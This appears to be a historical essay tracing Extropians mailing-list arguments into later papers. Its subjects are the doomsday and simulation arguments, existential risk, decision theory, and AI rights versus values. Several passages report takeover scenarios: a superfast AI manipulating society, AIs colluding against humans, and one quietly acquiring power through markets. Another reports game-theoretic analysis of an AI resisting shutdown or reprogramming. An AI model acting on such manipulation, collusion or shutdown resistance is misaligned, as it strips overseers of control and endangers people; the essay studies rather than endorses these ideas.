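Hanson and Yudkowsky continued their argument about takeoff by email and then on a blog. Three other arguments from the Extropians list ended up in academic papers, mostly by Nick Bostrom. They were about how many people will ever live, whether we live in a computer simulation, and how humanity might destroy itself. Wei Dai carried a fourth, about how to make decisions, from one forum to another.

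A paper is more likely to have drawn on the list if its author thanks or cites other subscribers, or repeats something he had posted there himself. Old messages that resemble later papers are easy to find, but they are weaker evidence because two people can have the same idea independently, and Bostrom also tried out his ideas at conferences.

### The doomsday argument

In July 1997, Bostrom asked the Extropians to return to a puzzle they had discussed about six months earlier without settling it (*The Doomsday argument*, Bostrom 1997). He thought the argument might refute the core of the transhumanist world-view. It is an example of anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from one's existence as an observer at a particular place and time. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter had thought of the Doomsday argument about fifteen years before, and the philosopher John Leslie had recently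 written a book about it.

Bostrom explained it with two urns:

1. One urn contains ten numbered balls and the other contains a million, but you don't know which is which.
2. You draw a ball from the left urn, and it is number 7.
3. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so the result is 100,000 times likelier if the left urn is the small one.
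4. If you started with even odds, you should now be 99.999 per cent sure that it is.

In the argument, people numbered in order of birth take the place of the balls. Bostrom put our number at about sixty billion. If the number of people who will ever live is either 100 billion or ten trillion, a person picked at random from them is a hundred times more likely to have our number under the smaller total. Someone who had given the smaller total a 1 per cent chance should therefore raise it to about 50 per cent.

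This was unwelcome to people who hoped their descendants would fill the galaxy, but Bostrom didn't conclude that the end was near. In a later exchange with Hanson, he said the argument had a misleading name and ruled out some futures but left many very different ones open.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson and Bostrom argued about this at length in August 1998. Hanson objected that the argument assumes you would have existed no matter how many people there were. He wrote that the argument "evaporates" if you are more likely to find yourself in a universe with more people.

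Suppose, as with the urns, that humanity will have either ten members or a million, with even odds. Your existence favours the million by 100,000 to one. Learning that you are number 7 favours the ten by the same ratio, so the two cancel out and the odds are even again.

Bostrom replied that he had once thought this objection refuted the argument, but had since found serious problems with it. One was that if larger populations are always more likely, even a tiny chance that the universe contains infinitely many people becomes a certainty. Hanson later admitted that his own related approach seemed to have the same problem.

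They also disagreed about the reference class, philosophers' term for everyone you should count as someone you might have been. Hanson (1998) invented four tiny universes in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument* to show how much this choice matters. Humans never evolve in the first, the second has one human, the third has three, and the fourth has three humans and four posthumans. A woman alive when the first human appears can rule out only the first universe. If all four were equally likely to begin with, she should give the one-human universe a one-in-three chance.

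A believer in the doomsday argument divides each universe's probability among its members. The woman's chance of being that particular human is then 1 in the second universe, 1/3 in the third and 1/7 in the fourth, so the probability of the early end rises to 1/(1 + 1/3 + 1/7), or 68 per cent. (Hanson wrote 72, apparently a slip.) The probability is 60 per cent if posthumans don't count as members, and 32 per cent, slightly less than she started with, if monkeys do.

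On the list, Hanson had suggested counting all animals, or all conscious minds. Bostrom asked whether Hanson could forget whether he was a human or a flatworm and still be the same rational being. This objection is a fair reason to leave out flatworms, but it doesn't settle whether to include posthumans, on whom the argument's force depends heavily.

At the end of the month, Hanson (1998), in *Doomsday Closing Argument*, said he needed to stop and summarised his position. He imagined waking up in a hotel with a hangover, remembering only that he was a musician on tour. If a quarter of musicians have lasting careers, and they spend three times as long in hotels as one-hit wonders do, then the two groups fill the same number of hotel rooms and his chance of having a lasting career is a half. Similarly, Hanson argued, people who had forgotten when they lived should be more optimistic about humanity,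 and remembering that they lived early would only return them to their original estimate. He concluded by pointing out that he did not have amnesia.

The essay uses the same example. Hanson had told subscribers that week that the essay summarised his thinking on the topic, so it is clearly connected to the thread.

### From the list to *Anthropic Bias*

Bostrom also studied this kind of reasoning for his doctorate. He called the premise behind the doomsday argument the self-sampling assumption, which is that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all observers. In the philosophy journal article *The Doomsday argument, Adam & Eve, UN⁺⁺, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) argued for the assumption and then examined some bizarre consequences it seems to have, such as psychic powers and causes that come after their effects.

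His book *Anthropic Bias* followed in 2002. In it he thanks more than forty people by name, including Hanson, Finney and Dai. Dai wasn't persuaded by the self-sampling assumption, the subject of the argument he moved to the everything-list that June.

Hanson's side of the debate had less visible influence later. He had proposed starting from physical matter instead of observers. The atoms that make up a person could have formed a rock, he argued, so "I" could have been a rock. The later essay *Anthropics without Reference Classes* proposes a physics-based approach and describes it as similar to Hanson's, but this doesn't show that the idea came from him.

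### The simulation argument

Bostrom's best-known argument also involves counting observers. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, which appeared in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2003, he reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A computer that reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail would be conscious.
2. A "posthuman" civilisation, with most of the technology that physics allows, could simulate the whole mental history of its ancestors.
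3. Unless hardly any civilisations get that far, or hardly any of those want to run such simulations, simulated people will greatly outnumber the original ones.
4. Somebody with no evidence about which group they belong to should assume that they are probably in the larger one.

For the second step, Bostrom used an estimate from Bradbury's work on Matrioshka brains that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second. He estimated that simulating all human thought so far would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. The multiplication in his footnote gives about ten times as many, but even then the computer would need only a tiny fraction of a second.

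The third step has a simple formula. Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, *q* the fraction of those interested in simulating their ancestors, and *n* the average number of simulations each interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people who are simulated is then *pqn*/(*pqn* + 1). Suppose only one civilisation in a thousand becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those is interested, and each of these runs a billion simulations. Then *pqn* is 10,000, and 99.99 per cent of people are simulated. Since *n* could be enormous, either *p* or *q* is almost zero, or nearly everyone like us is in a simulation.

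Bostrom denied that this relied on the doomsday argument's premise. That argument treats you as a random sample from everyone who will ever live, although you know you were born early. His fourth step applies only when you have no information about which group you are in. He compared this to not knowing whether you have a gene with no visible effects. If 30 per cent of people have the gene and you haven't been tested, you should think there is a 30 per cent chance that you have it.

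### What the list contributed

The Extropians were discussing the simulation argument two years before it appeared in a journal. *How To Live In A Simulation* (Hanson, 2001), posted to the list on 13 March 2001, linked to an essay on how to behave if you might be simulated. That evening Bostrom told the list that his own argument left three possibilities. He hoped that posthumans lose interest in simulating their ancestors. The other hopeful possibility was that we are in a simulation, but then whoever was running it might switch it off once we became posthuman and needed more computation.

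In the essay, Hanson imagined somebody in the future ordering a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium. A simulated guest who wanted to keep existing should make sure everyone has a good time, and needn't save for retirement. He advised readers who might be simulated to live more for today, be entertaining and keep famous people interested in them, because the person who ordered the simulation might be playing one of the famous people.

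Finney counted 21 "ifs" in this. He thought nobody could draw useful conclusions without knowing what the simulators wanted, and that they might well punish people for behaving selfishly. He also objected to Hanson's suggestion that some of the people around us might not be conscious, because many philosophers think such "zombies" are impossible. Hanson replied that he had meant something much cruder than zombies, and that the people in a crowd might be simple programs that mumble "peas and carrots", as film extras supposedly once did. He repeated this explanation almost word for word in the June version of his essay and thanked Finney there, so the list probably improved the text.

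That July, Chris Hibbert, another subscriber, told the list that Bostrom's argument was plausible but gave people no reason to change their behavior. Bostrom's current view is closer to Hibbert's than to Hanson's. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) says that Hanson's considerations may be sound but are weak, and recommends brushing your teeth and being kind to people and animals whether or not you are simulated.

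The list doesn't seem to have given Bostrom the idea. He recalls trying a rough version on colleagues during conference coffee breaks for a couple of years, then working out the rigorous one on his way to the gym and during his workout one evening at Yale. He doesn't mention the Extropians. Hanson wrote that reading Bostrom's paper had "immediately inspired" his own essay, so the paper came before the thread. In December 2001, Bostrom told subscribers that an earlier version of the paper had been "leaked" and discussed on the list (Bostrom, 2001, *New website*).

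Finney found an older message that looks like a source. In February 1996 Lee Corbin had asked the Extropians what they would do if they learned that their whole experience was virtual reality. Corbin thought he would stop caring about other people's feelings, except where they could retaliate. Hanson agreed that Corbin had taken the idea seriously, and later thanked him too. Corbin's message is related to Hanson's question but only resembles Bostrom's argument, because Corbin assumed that somebody had already convinced you that you were in a simulation, while Bostrom gave a reason to suspect it.

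Still, the paper has plenty of traces of the list. Bostrom thanked Finney, Hanson, Yudkowsky and Mitchell Porter in the 2001 version, and by 2003 had added Bradbury, who would still return to the list for this subject. On the list and in the 2001 version, Bostrom said he had disproved the "transhumanist dogma" that we are likely to have descendants who run ancestor simulations. He changed "dogma" to "belief" for his new readers in the *Philosophical Quarterly*.

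The paragraph distinguishing the simulation argument from the doomsday argument may have come from a mailing list too. When Bostrom announced the paper on the everything-list, someone objected that part of it was just the doomsday argument again, and Bostrom explained the difference the next day. The main text of the 2001 version has no such explanation, but the published paper does. A journal referee could have raised the same objection, so this evidence is only suggestive.

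In 2019 the podcaster Joe Rogan pressed Bostrom on a fourth option, that we are the originals. Nichols had already raised this objection with the Extropians, though Rogan gave no sign of knowing that. In his FAQ, Bostrom answers that if everyone guessed that they came before the simulations, almost everyone would be wrong.

### Existential risk

On 12 May 2001, Bostrom (2001), in *Existential Risks*, announced a paper on how humanity might end. It began as a talk at a Foresight Institute meeting, and he was about to give it again in Berlin. The institute's website also carried his request for comments, so the Extropians were one of several audiences for the paper.

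In the published version, Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal. He defined it as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition means that humanity could survive and still suffer an existential disaster. He divided such disasters into four kinds:

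- bangs, in which intelligent life dies out suddenly;
- crunches, in which people survive but can never become posthuman;
- shrieks, in which they become posthuman in some very narrow and undesirable form;
- whimpers, in which a posthuman civilisation gradually loses everything we value.

He ranked the bangs roughly by probability and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of our simulation. His example was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

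The new example improves on the one about park benches that Bostrom sent to the Extropians in 1998, because it doesn't require anyone to choose a strange goal. The machine does the damage while carrying out an ordinary request. Bostrom doesn't cite the old message, but he is developing the same idea.

Subscribers soon began to cite the paper. In February 2002, when Finney was sorting through ways the world might end, Brian Atkins recommended it to the list as one of the more definitive works on the subject. In June 2006, Yudkowsky sent SL4, extropy-chat and six other addresses drafts of two chapters for a book that Bostrom was editing. In the message, *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) warned that he might not have time for much more editing but could still correct any gross mistakes.

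### The Future of Humanity Institute

By then Bostrom had an institute at Oxford. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist, gave the university more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the money for the institute was enough to employ a few people for three years. Anders Sandberg, one of the first, started in January 2006.

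Two Extropians could now spend their working days on subjects they had once discussed in their spare time. The institute's early research was mostly about the ethics of human enhancement. One of its workshops also led to a plan by Sandberg and Bostrom for making uploading feasible. AI became a main subject only in the early 2010s, when Bostrom was writing a book about catastrophic risks and the chapter on AI grew into the whole project.

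That chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014). Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised the book, and Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on AI risk. It also received scholarly attention, including Brundage's review "Taking superintelligence seriously" (2015) in the journal *Futures*.

At least one idea in *Superintelligence* has a clear precedent on the list. In March 2001, in the simulation thread, Bostrom remarked that "thought crimes" would take on a new meaning once a mind's thoughts were detailed enough to be conscious themselves. A very advanced being might harm somebody just by imagining that person's misery in enough detail. In the book, published thirteen years later, he calls this "mind crime". A summary on the website of IEET, a technology ethics institute, lists it among the three ways he thought a superintelligence could fail disastrously.

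The institute closed in April 2024, after years of conflict with Oxford's philosophy faculty. The university had stopped it from hiring in late 2020. Staff joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", the effort of reading and writing 308 emails, which was how many it had taken to get one small grant into their account. Unlike the Extropy Institute, which had run short of money and helpers, Bostrom's institute had willing donors but couldn't use their money freely. The institute was also partly at fault, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a senior researcher who resigned in 2021, wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and had neglected relations with the university.

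### Wei Dai and decision theory

Wei Dai worked on similar questions without an institute or a series of journal papers. His messages are spread over the Extropians list, the everything-list, SL4, LessWrong and at least two smaller lists, which makes it hard to follow how his ideas developed.

The best-known result is updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009. People normally look at the evidence, revise their beliefs and then choose the best action. He suggested instead choosing in advance the best rule for responding to whatever evidence you might see, then sticking to it.

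A puzzle from LessWrong shows the difference. Somebody who can predict your behaviour perfectly tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after tails. Once you have seen tails, paying just costs you $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so under Dai's theory you should pay.

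This also avoids the dispute between Bostrom and Hanson over what you should believe after learning that you exist, because Dai's approach lets you choose a rule without settling that question. Dai had been criticising the self-sampling assumption since at least 2002, so his theory probably draws partly on those arguments, but its connection to the Extropians list is much weaker than in Bostrom's case. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed a closely related theory and wrote it up as a paper.

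Dai's theory did well without being published in a journal, but it caught on after he put it into a single essay with a permanent address, which made it much more like a paper than the earlier emails.

### Why the papers lasted

A paper's simplest advantage was that people could refer to it. Atkins could answer a thread about the end of the world with one link, and anyone who disagreed knew which text to criticise. On the list, the best statement of an argument might be in a late reply to a thread someone else had started.

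A published paper could also be corrected years later, which was unlikely to happen to an email on the list. Bostrom's website on the simulation argument lists many criticisms and replies, including a 2011 article that reports a mistake in the original reasoning and offers two ways to fix it.

Papers also reached philosophers who had never heard of the Extropians, but as a result the list dropped out of accounts of where the ideas came from. Several former Extropians were among LessWrong's early writers, yet the site's reference page *Simulation argument* begins its account with Bostrom's 2003 paper, which it says popularised the idea.

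Bostrom's job mattered at least as much as the format. Other specialists left the Extropians list because their work took up all their time, but universities paid Bostrom to work on these arguments, and he had years to answer objections. Arguments by people with other jobs fared worse. Corbin's message about virtual reality predates the archive, but anyone can read it today because Finney kept a copy for five years and pasted it below his reply to Hanson.

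## Arguments that stayed on the list or ended there

Most arguments on the Extropians list never became papers, but many of them outlived the list's best years all the same. A simple test helps to sort them:

- An argument ended if its authors stopped developing it after about 2003 and nobody in another forum took it up.
- It stayed if it continued only on extropy-chat.
- It changed if people elsewhere kept asking the question but gave a different answer.

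In this section, "ended" means only that no successor has turned up. A single later essay can prove that an argument survived, but it is much harder to show that one ended, because the records have large gaps. The public archives have nothing from before July 1996 and are missing most of 2003, when the test begins. Some smaller lists were private. People also rediscover ideas under new names, which a search for the old names will miss.

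### Law instead of values

In August 1996, in the thread "Thinking about the future...", Max More worried about what might happen if superintelligent machines arrived before good robots. The machines would need people for physical work, but they would also run in the networks people depended on, so they could extort a great deal. He wanted researchers to pay attention to the values they built into them.

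Hanson replied that More attributed "too much to values and too little to social institutions". He argued that deterrence, law and mutual dependence usually keep the United States from war with Mexico and tall people from slaughtering short ones, and that how much each group values the other has little to do with it. He thought people had little to fear from AIs that weren't enslaved, owned property and had allies among nations and companies, except for people whose jobs an AI could do better for less money.

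Bostrom asked Hanson whether he really meant that a somewhat malicious AI would behave because harming people was illegal. Hanson said he did. In the worst case, he said, people would hunt the AI down and kill it, and if that wasn't enough of a deterrent, they might kill all its kin too, which he called "an ancient idea."

Bostrom then imagined a machine a million times faster than a brain, which might manipulate a whole society through suggestions that each seemed reasonable. If it were malicious and had no rivals, he thought it could probably annihilate humanity within decades. Dan Clemmensen thought it would take weeks. Hanson conceded that one "mean super-AI" far ahead of everyone else would have the world at its mercy, but he expected AIs to stay fairly close in ability and so be able to police each other.

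Bostrom replied that an AI that found a radical improvement to its own design might leave the others behind after all. Even if it didn't, people would use its discoveries to build the others, which might inherit its values. The AIs could then tacitly agree to get rid of "the human pest" instead of policing one another. The same could happen if every AI got its values from the powerful group that built the first one, or if very intelligent minds tend to converge on the same values.

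Other subscribers doubted that property rights would last. Hanson had advised people who wanted a life of leisure to get rich before the machines arrived, and to resist spending everything or making copies of themselves. Tim Freeman answered that if newcomers used resources far more productively, owners might be unable to afford the rising cost of defending their property, though he didn't know how it would turn out. In 1999 O'Regan expected the Singularity to leave ideas about property "in tatters". Lyle, in *Transforming ourselves*, defined a transhuman as anyone who can ignore the law. By that definition, the protection Hanson relied on would fail as soon as people needed it.

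Hanson took the argument to Overcoming Bias. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he asked readers to imagine having to emigrate. They would look for a country where they could earn a living, buy things cheaply and live safely, and they wouldn't choose it by reading a survey of the inhabitants' values. He thought people should judge robots the same way. Once robots were vastly more capable, the choice would be more like picking a country to retire to, where what matters most is that the locals respect your property. *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, a later guide to his side of the debate with Yudkowsky, dates the post to October 2009 and lists it first.

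He was more specific in *Chalmers Reply #2*, which recommended strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts. Older generations could use these contracts to save for later life and to pay younger generations to preserve particular loyalties. If the robots' own society depended on contracts, they would hesitate to break their contracts with people, in case contracts in general stopped being honoured.

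A commenter imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal. The AIs would subsidise oxygen for everyone who already needed it and charge new users the market rate. The commenter asked on what basis ten billion humans could object. This is a more vivid form of Freeman's worry, since a law protects people only while those who can change it want to keep it.

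In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholars Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a similar case with formal game theory, starting from the fact that AI companies own their systems. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent, so it will want to switch the first off or reprogram it. The AI has good reason to resist, which gives people more reason to shut it down. Each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off at peace. Threatening to punish the AI does little to deter it, because it already expects to be switched off. This is a serious problem for Hanson's plan to hunt down bad machines, though he had assumed from the start that the AIs wouldn't be slaves.

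Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, because the destroyed side couldn't sue. But people could repeatedly trade computing power to AIs for things like a cure for a cancer. If destroying the other side is worth 100 and each year of trade is worth 10, a side that expects more than ten years of trade does better to keep the peace.

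The argument's weak point is what people would have to sell. Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, expected robots or their owners to eventually receive almost all the money paid for work. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI that is better at everything might still leave some jobs to people, because its own time is worth more elsewhere. But if people contribute little enough, a year of trade might be worth 0.1 instead of 10, and the AI would have to look a thousand years ahead.

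Two other recent papers take up the objections. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs inalienable ownership of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computers they need. It argues that AIs would stay loyal to this system partly because it protected them from each other. Hanson had similarly hoped that robots would use the same law among themselves as with people. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) combines rights with a transparent procedure for monitoring dangerous AIs and responding to them, and concedes that both sides would have to accept the drawbacks. Neither proposal really answers Bostrom's point that AIs with the same values might not need protection from one another.

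The argument about law has survived, and it is doing better now than it did on the list. Hanson's blog posts clearly continue his messages to the list. The connection to the legal papers is much less certain, because a resemblance doesn't show where an idea came from. But Salib and Goldstein thank workshop participants at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, so the idea at least passed through a place where former Extropians worked.

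### Keeping up with the machines

Extropians who hoped to merge with their technology had another way to avoid the problem. In his 1998 revision of the Principles, More still expected people to "co-evolve with the products of our minds".

That September, in the discussion of Vinge's singularity, Mike Lorrey argued that the Singularity was a horizon that nobody would ever reach. As technology made people more intelligent, they would see further ahead, and the incomprehensible part of the future would recede. He told those who fell behind not to feel bad, since there would always be "niches and reservations" for them.

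Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would see it as a horizon, but he doubted that they would still be the same person. When a four-cell embryo becomes a child, one could say that it has been enhanced, but the change is so large that the word seems wrong. He also considered computer systems made of many constantly changing processes. If some of those were as capable as a human, it would be hard to say which was "us". Enhancement could therefore succeed completely without preserving the people who had hoped to benefit from it.

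The argument for uploading or merging with AI has also survived outside the list. At Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom worked on a plan for uploading. According to Mindplex, former Extropians at a January 2026 debate discussed merging with AI as a possibly safer path if nobody can align it. Yudkowsky was sceptical. Den Otter had wanted to upload for safety in 2000, but More's Principles had presented merging mainly as a way to grow. Safety now seems to be the more important reason.

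It is also harder to believe in than it was in the 1990s. AI has improved much faster than brain scanning, and if Yudkowsky is right about takeoff, there would be no time to catch up afterwards.

### Bradbury's computers around a star

Subscribers had been designing enormous computers since the days when the list was private. In *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains*, Bradbury (2004) said Perry Metzger probably deserved credit for the planet-sized "Jupiter Brain". Bradbury and Sandberg were both exploring the limits of computing between 1997 and 1999, and Bradbury wanted something larger than a Jupiter Brain.

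The physicist Freeman Dyson had suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with a swarm of orbiting objects to collect its light. Bradbury, who had studied microbiology, added the idea of one organism living off what another produces. In a Matrioshka Brain, shells of computers nest like Russian dolls, and each runs on the heat given off by the shell inside it. He had read that a good name helps people remember an idea, as "black hole" had done.

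Because no signal can travel faster than light, the larger a brain is, the longer signals take to travel between its parts. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury concluded that the best design depends on the problem. A Jupiter Brain might be quicker for some problems, but a Matrioshka Brain would be best for the largest ones, or for supporting the most thought. When Jeff Davis praised his paper on the subject in December 1999, Bradbury was flattered but warned that it was "more a collection of notes" than a formal presentation. Discussion of the subject was still continuing in October 2002, when a subscriber called Avatar Polymorph expected superintelligences to spend their time thinking about beauty, love and other cosmologies.

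Bradbury eventually published a formal version, but for people looking for extraterrestrials. *Extrope Robert Bradbury Has Died* (Dvorsky, 2011) describes the paper Bradbury wrote with Milan Ćirković for *New Astronomy* in 2006. They argued that civilisations of digital minds would care above all about efficient computing, and would be compact and very hard to detect, especially in the outer parts of the galaxy. This offered a fairly cheerful explanation of why nobody has seen any. Bradbury thought astronomers should spend less time listening for radio messages and look in the infrared for signs of huge structures such as Matrioshka Brains.

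By the test, this argument changed, because the Extropians had asked what a superintelligence could build and Bradbury ended up asking how to detect one that somebody else had built. The new question was easier to work on, since astronomers can look for infrared light now but nobody can take a planet apart. Bradbury died in early 2011, aged 54. He had been working on another study of search methods, which was to appear after his death. Bostrom's use of Bradbury's estimates in the simulation argument has probably brought the idea to more readers than either paper.

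### Chislenko's networks

In October 1996, in a thread called "Perversion attacks", subscribers were discussing how a hostile intelligence might take over. Alexander Chislenko, an early promoter of collaborative filtering, thought an intelligent attacker would find it easier not to attack. It could gain much of the world's power without a fight by building better search engines and brokering deals in online markets. Eventually people would be too weak to resist, but by then it would own practically everything and might have little interest in them.

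He suspected that something like this was already happening without any single machine in charge. The technological system used more energy, materials and information than "naked humans" did. Most people, including powerful ones, didn't know about the processes that mattered most to civilisation. He thought people from one culture were so alike in their opinions and habits that their computers might well be more varied. All this looked to him like a collective mind that wasn't intelligent yet.

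Hanson had recommended giving AIs property two months before Chislenko described his scenario. The scenario is awkward for Hanson because an AI could obey every law, honour every contract and still end up with nearly everything.

In *Technology as Extension of Human Functional Architecture*, Chislenko (1997) tried to find a pattern behind technological progress as a whole. According to the Fandom article *Alexander Chislenko*, he also coined "fyborg", short for "functional cyborg", for people who extend themselves with ordinary things like contact lenses and mobile phones.

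In the 1998 discussion, the subscriber Damien Sullivan borrowed Chislenko's term "liquid intelligence" and applied it to the market economy. His examples were Silicon Valley companies, which form, dissolve and recombine, and the huge structure that "crystallized" in the 1960s to send people to the Moon, then broke up when it proved too expensive to keep. He argued that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747, so firms were already superintelligences and, in this sense, the Singularity had happened. He thought linking brains directly would transform individual lives but might change much less about what large groups could do.

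Chislenko died on 8 May 2000, at forty. Yudkowsky, who had never met him, wrote that his writings would "continue to touch minds, while humanity survives". But no one seems to have developed the ideas in them. Others have since described civilisation as a kind of superintelligence, but there is no sign that they got the idea from him.

Of the five arguments, only this one appears to have ended. His practical interest was much more successful, since software that predicts people's tastes from those of similar people is now widely used.

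### Progress as the answer to risk

Many Extropians thought the best protection against dangerous technology was more technology. The 1998 Principles favoured "surging ahead" over stagnation, but allowed for care with powerful inventions. Goertzel described a group that wanted every kind of technology "as fast as possible", and Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity just as quickly until he changed his mind about what an AI would do.

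Max More developed this attitude into the Proactionary Principle, which he opposed to the precautionary principle. One of the many versions of the precautionary principle, the Wingspread Declaration, calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even where science hasn't fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on the person proposing the activity.

The Extropy Institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004) promised a "ProActionary Statement" from that February's Vital Progress Summit, and More wrote the principle from the discussions there. More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, began with the freedom to innovate and set out seven factors to weigh. The most important were these:

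- Whoever proposes a restriction has to justify it.
- Known threats take precedence over hypothetical ones.
- Natural risks count as much as technological ones.
- The benefits lost by giving up a technology count as a cost.
- Restrictions are acceptable only where harm is both likely and severe, and they should be in proportion to it.

Max More argued that people who imagine the worst case for a new technology tend to assume that doing without it is harmless. He thought that if earlier generations had followed the precautionary principle, nobody would have chlorinated water or X-rays. He also argued that regulation could itself damage health by keeping people poorer.

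In November 2005 More sent extropy-chat an "almost-final" version of *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), now with ten parts, and asked for comments. The principle was the centre of a book he was halfway through writing. He had added rules for making forecasts, including the use of a devil's advocate, and a trigger for revisiting each decision once conditions had changed. He was still revising the principle in *The Proactionary Principle* (2008).

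The principle is hard to apply to superintelligence. In 2005, its preference for immediate and proven threats would have made rogue AI a low priority. But More also gave priority to irreversible harm and risks to human life, so someone who thought extinction was likely could use it to defend very strict controls. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore about how likely extinction is, which can't be determined from the principle.

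The burden of proof is a bigger problem. Max More recommended "learning by acting", which is good advice about pesticides because people can notice the damage and change course, but no one could do that after a mistake that killed everyone. It would also be very hard to prove beforehand that a particular machine would cause such a disaster.

The Proactionary Principle carried the Extropian view forward in a changed form. Extropians had responded to risk with enthusiasm, and More turned that enthusiasm into a way of weighing what would be lost by stopping. Other writers have adopted his vocabulary. For instance, a post on the Lifeboat Foundation's website criticizes Bostrom's approach to existential risk as "precautionary rather than proactionary" and not very transhumanist.

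More has since applied the same reasoning directly to AI in an essay called *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, objected that the essay seemed to leave people only two choices, either to be frightened and stop AI or to hurry towards its benefits. In June 2025, More began a series on the Singularity in *Extropic Thoughts* with an essay called "Putting Brakes on the Singularity".

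### Four Extropians in 2026

More and Yudkowsky argued about this again on 9 January 2026, with Sandberg and Vita-More, at an online Humanity+ event. More's warning that not building advanced AI is dangerous applies his rule about lost benefits. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) puts Sandberg in the middle, as someone who takes the risks seriously but thinks several layers of approximate safety might be enough.

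They also discussed a case for caution called "Moore's Law of Mad Science", the joke that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. The reply was that society should build a "technological immune system", with vaccines against biological threats and "lawyer bots" against AI ones. Mindplex's account also includes the idea that peace with AIs should depend on trade and concessions by both sides, and that AIs treated as slaves will find ways to free themselves. Hanson, who wasn't one of the four speakers, had told More much the same thing thirty years before.

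Vita-More seemed untroubled by the lack of agreement in the debate, telling the others, "We're all good people," and then, "We're not aligned." The debate is good evidence that the disagreement continues, but weaker evidence that it has spread, because the speakers had known one another for decades and the host was a transhumanist organisation. The new legal papers are a better sign that people with no attachment to the list find one of its questions worth answering.

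### Why some arguments had no successor

None of these arguments had an institute behind it, as existential risk did, so they depended heavily on individual authors. Hanson, who had a university job and his own blog, repeated the case for law for at least twenty years. Bradbury found a co-author. Chislenko died while the list was still growing, and Sullivan, who had used Chislenko's ideas well, said he was short of time.

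Chislenko's theory also lacked a clear question for others to take up. It is hard to say what a researcher should measure to test whether civilisation is slowly becoming a mind, or what would show that the claim was wrong. By contrast, Salib and Goldstein could turn the argument about law into a model and ask which rights would change the result.

A strong rival argument limited support for the case for law but didn't end it. In December 1998 Hanson suggested raising many AIs in contained environments, watching how they treated each other and releasing only those that seemed reliably moral. Yudkowsky replied that anything people could safely contain wasn't the kind of AI they needed to worry about. Hanson answered that great powers would develop from smaller ones, which might pass on their morals. But to anyone who expected a hard takeoff, courts and contracts looked as irrelevant as the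 contained environments. Most of the two dozen experts Hanson met at a 2009 workshop still thought the important thing was to give robots the right values.
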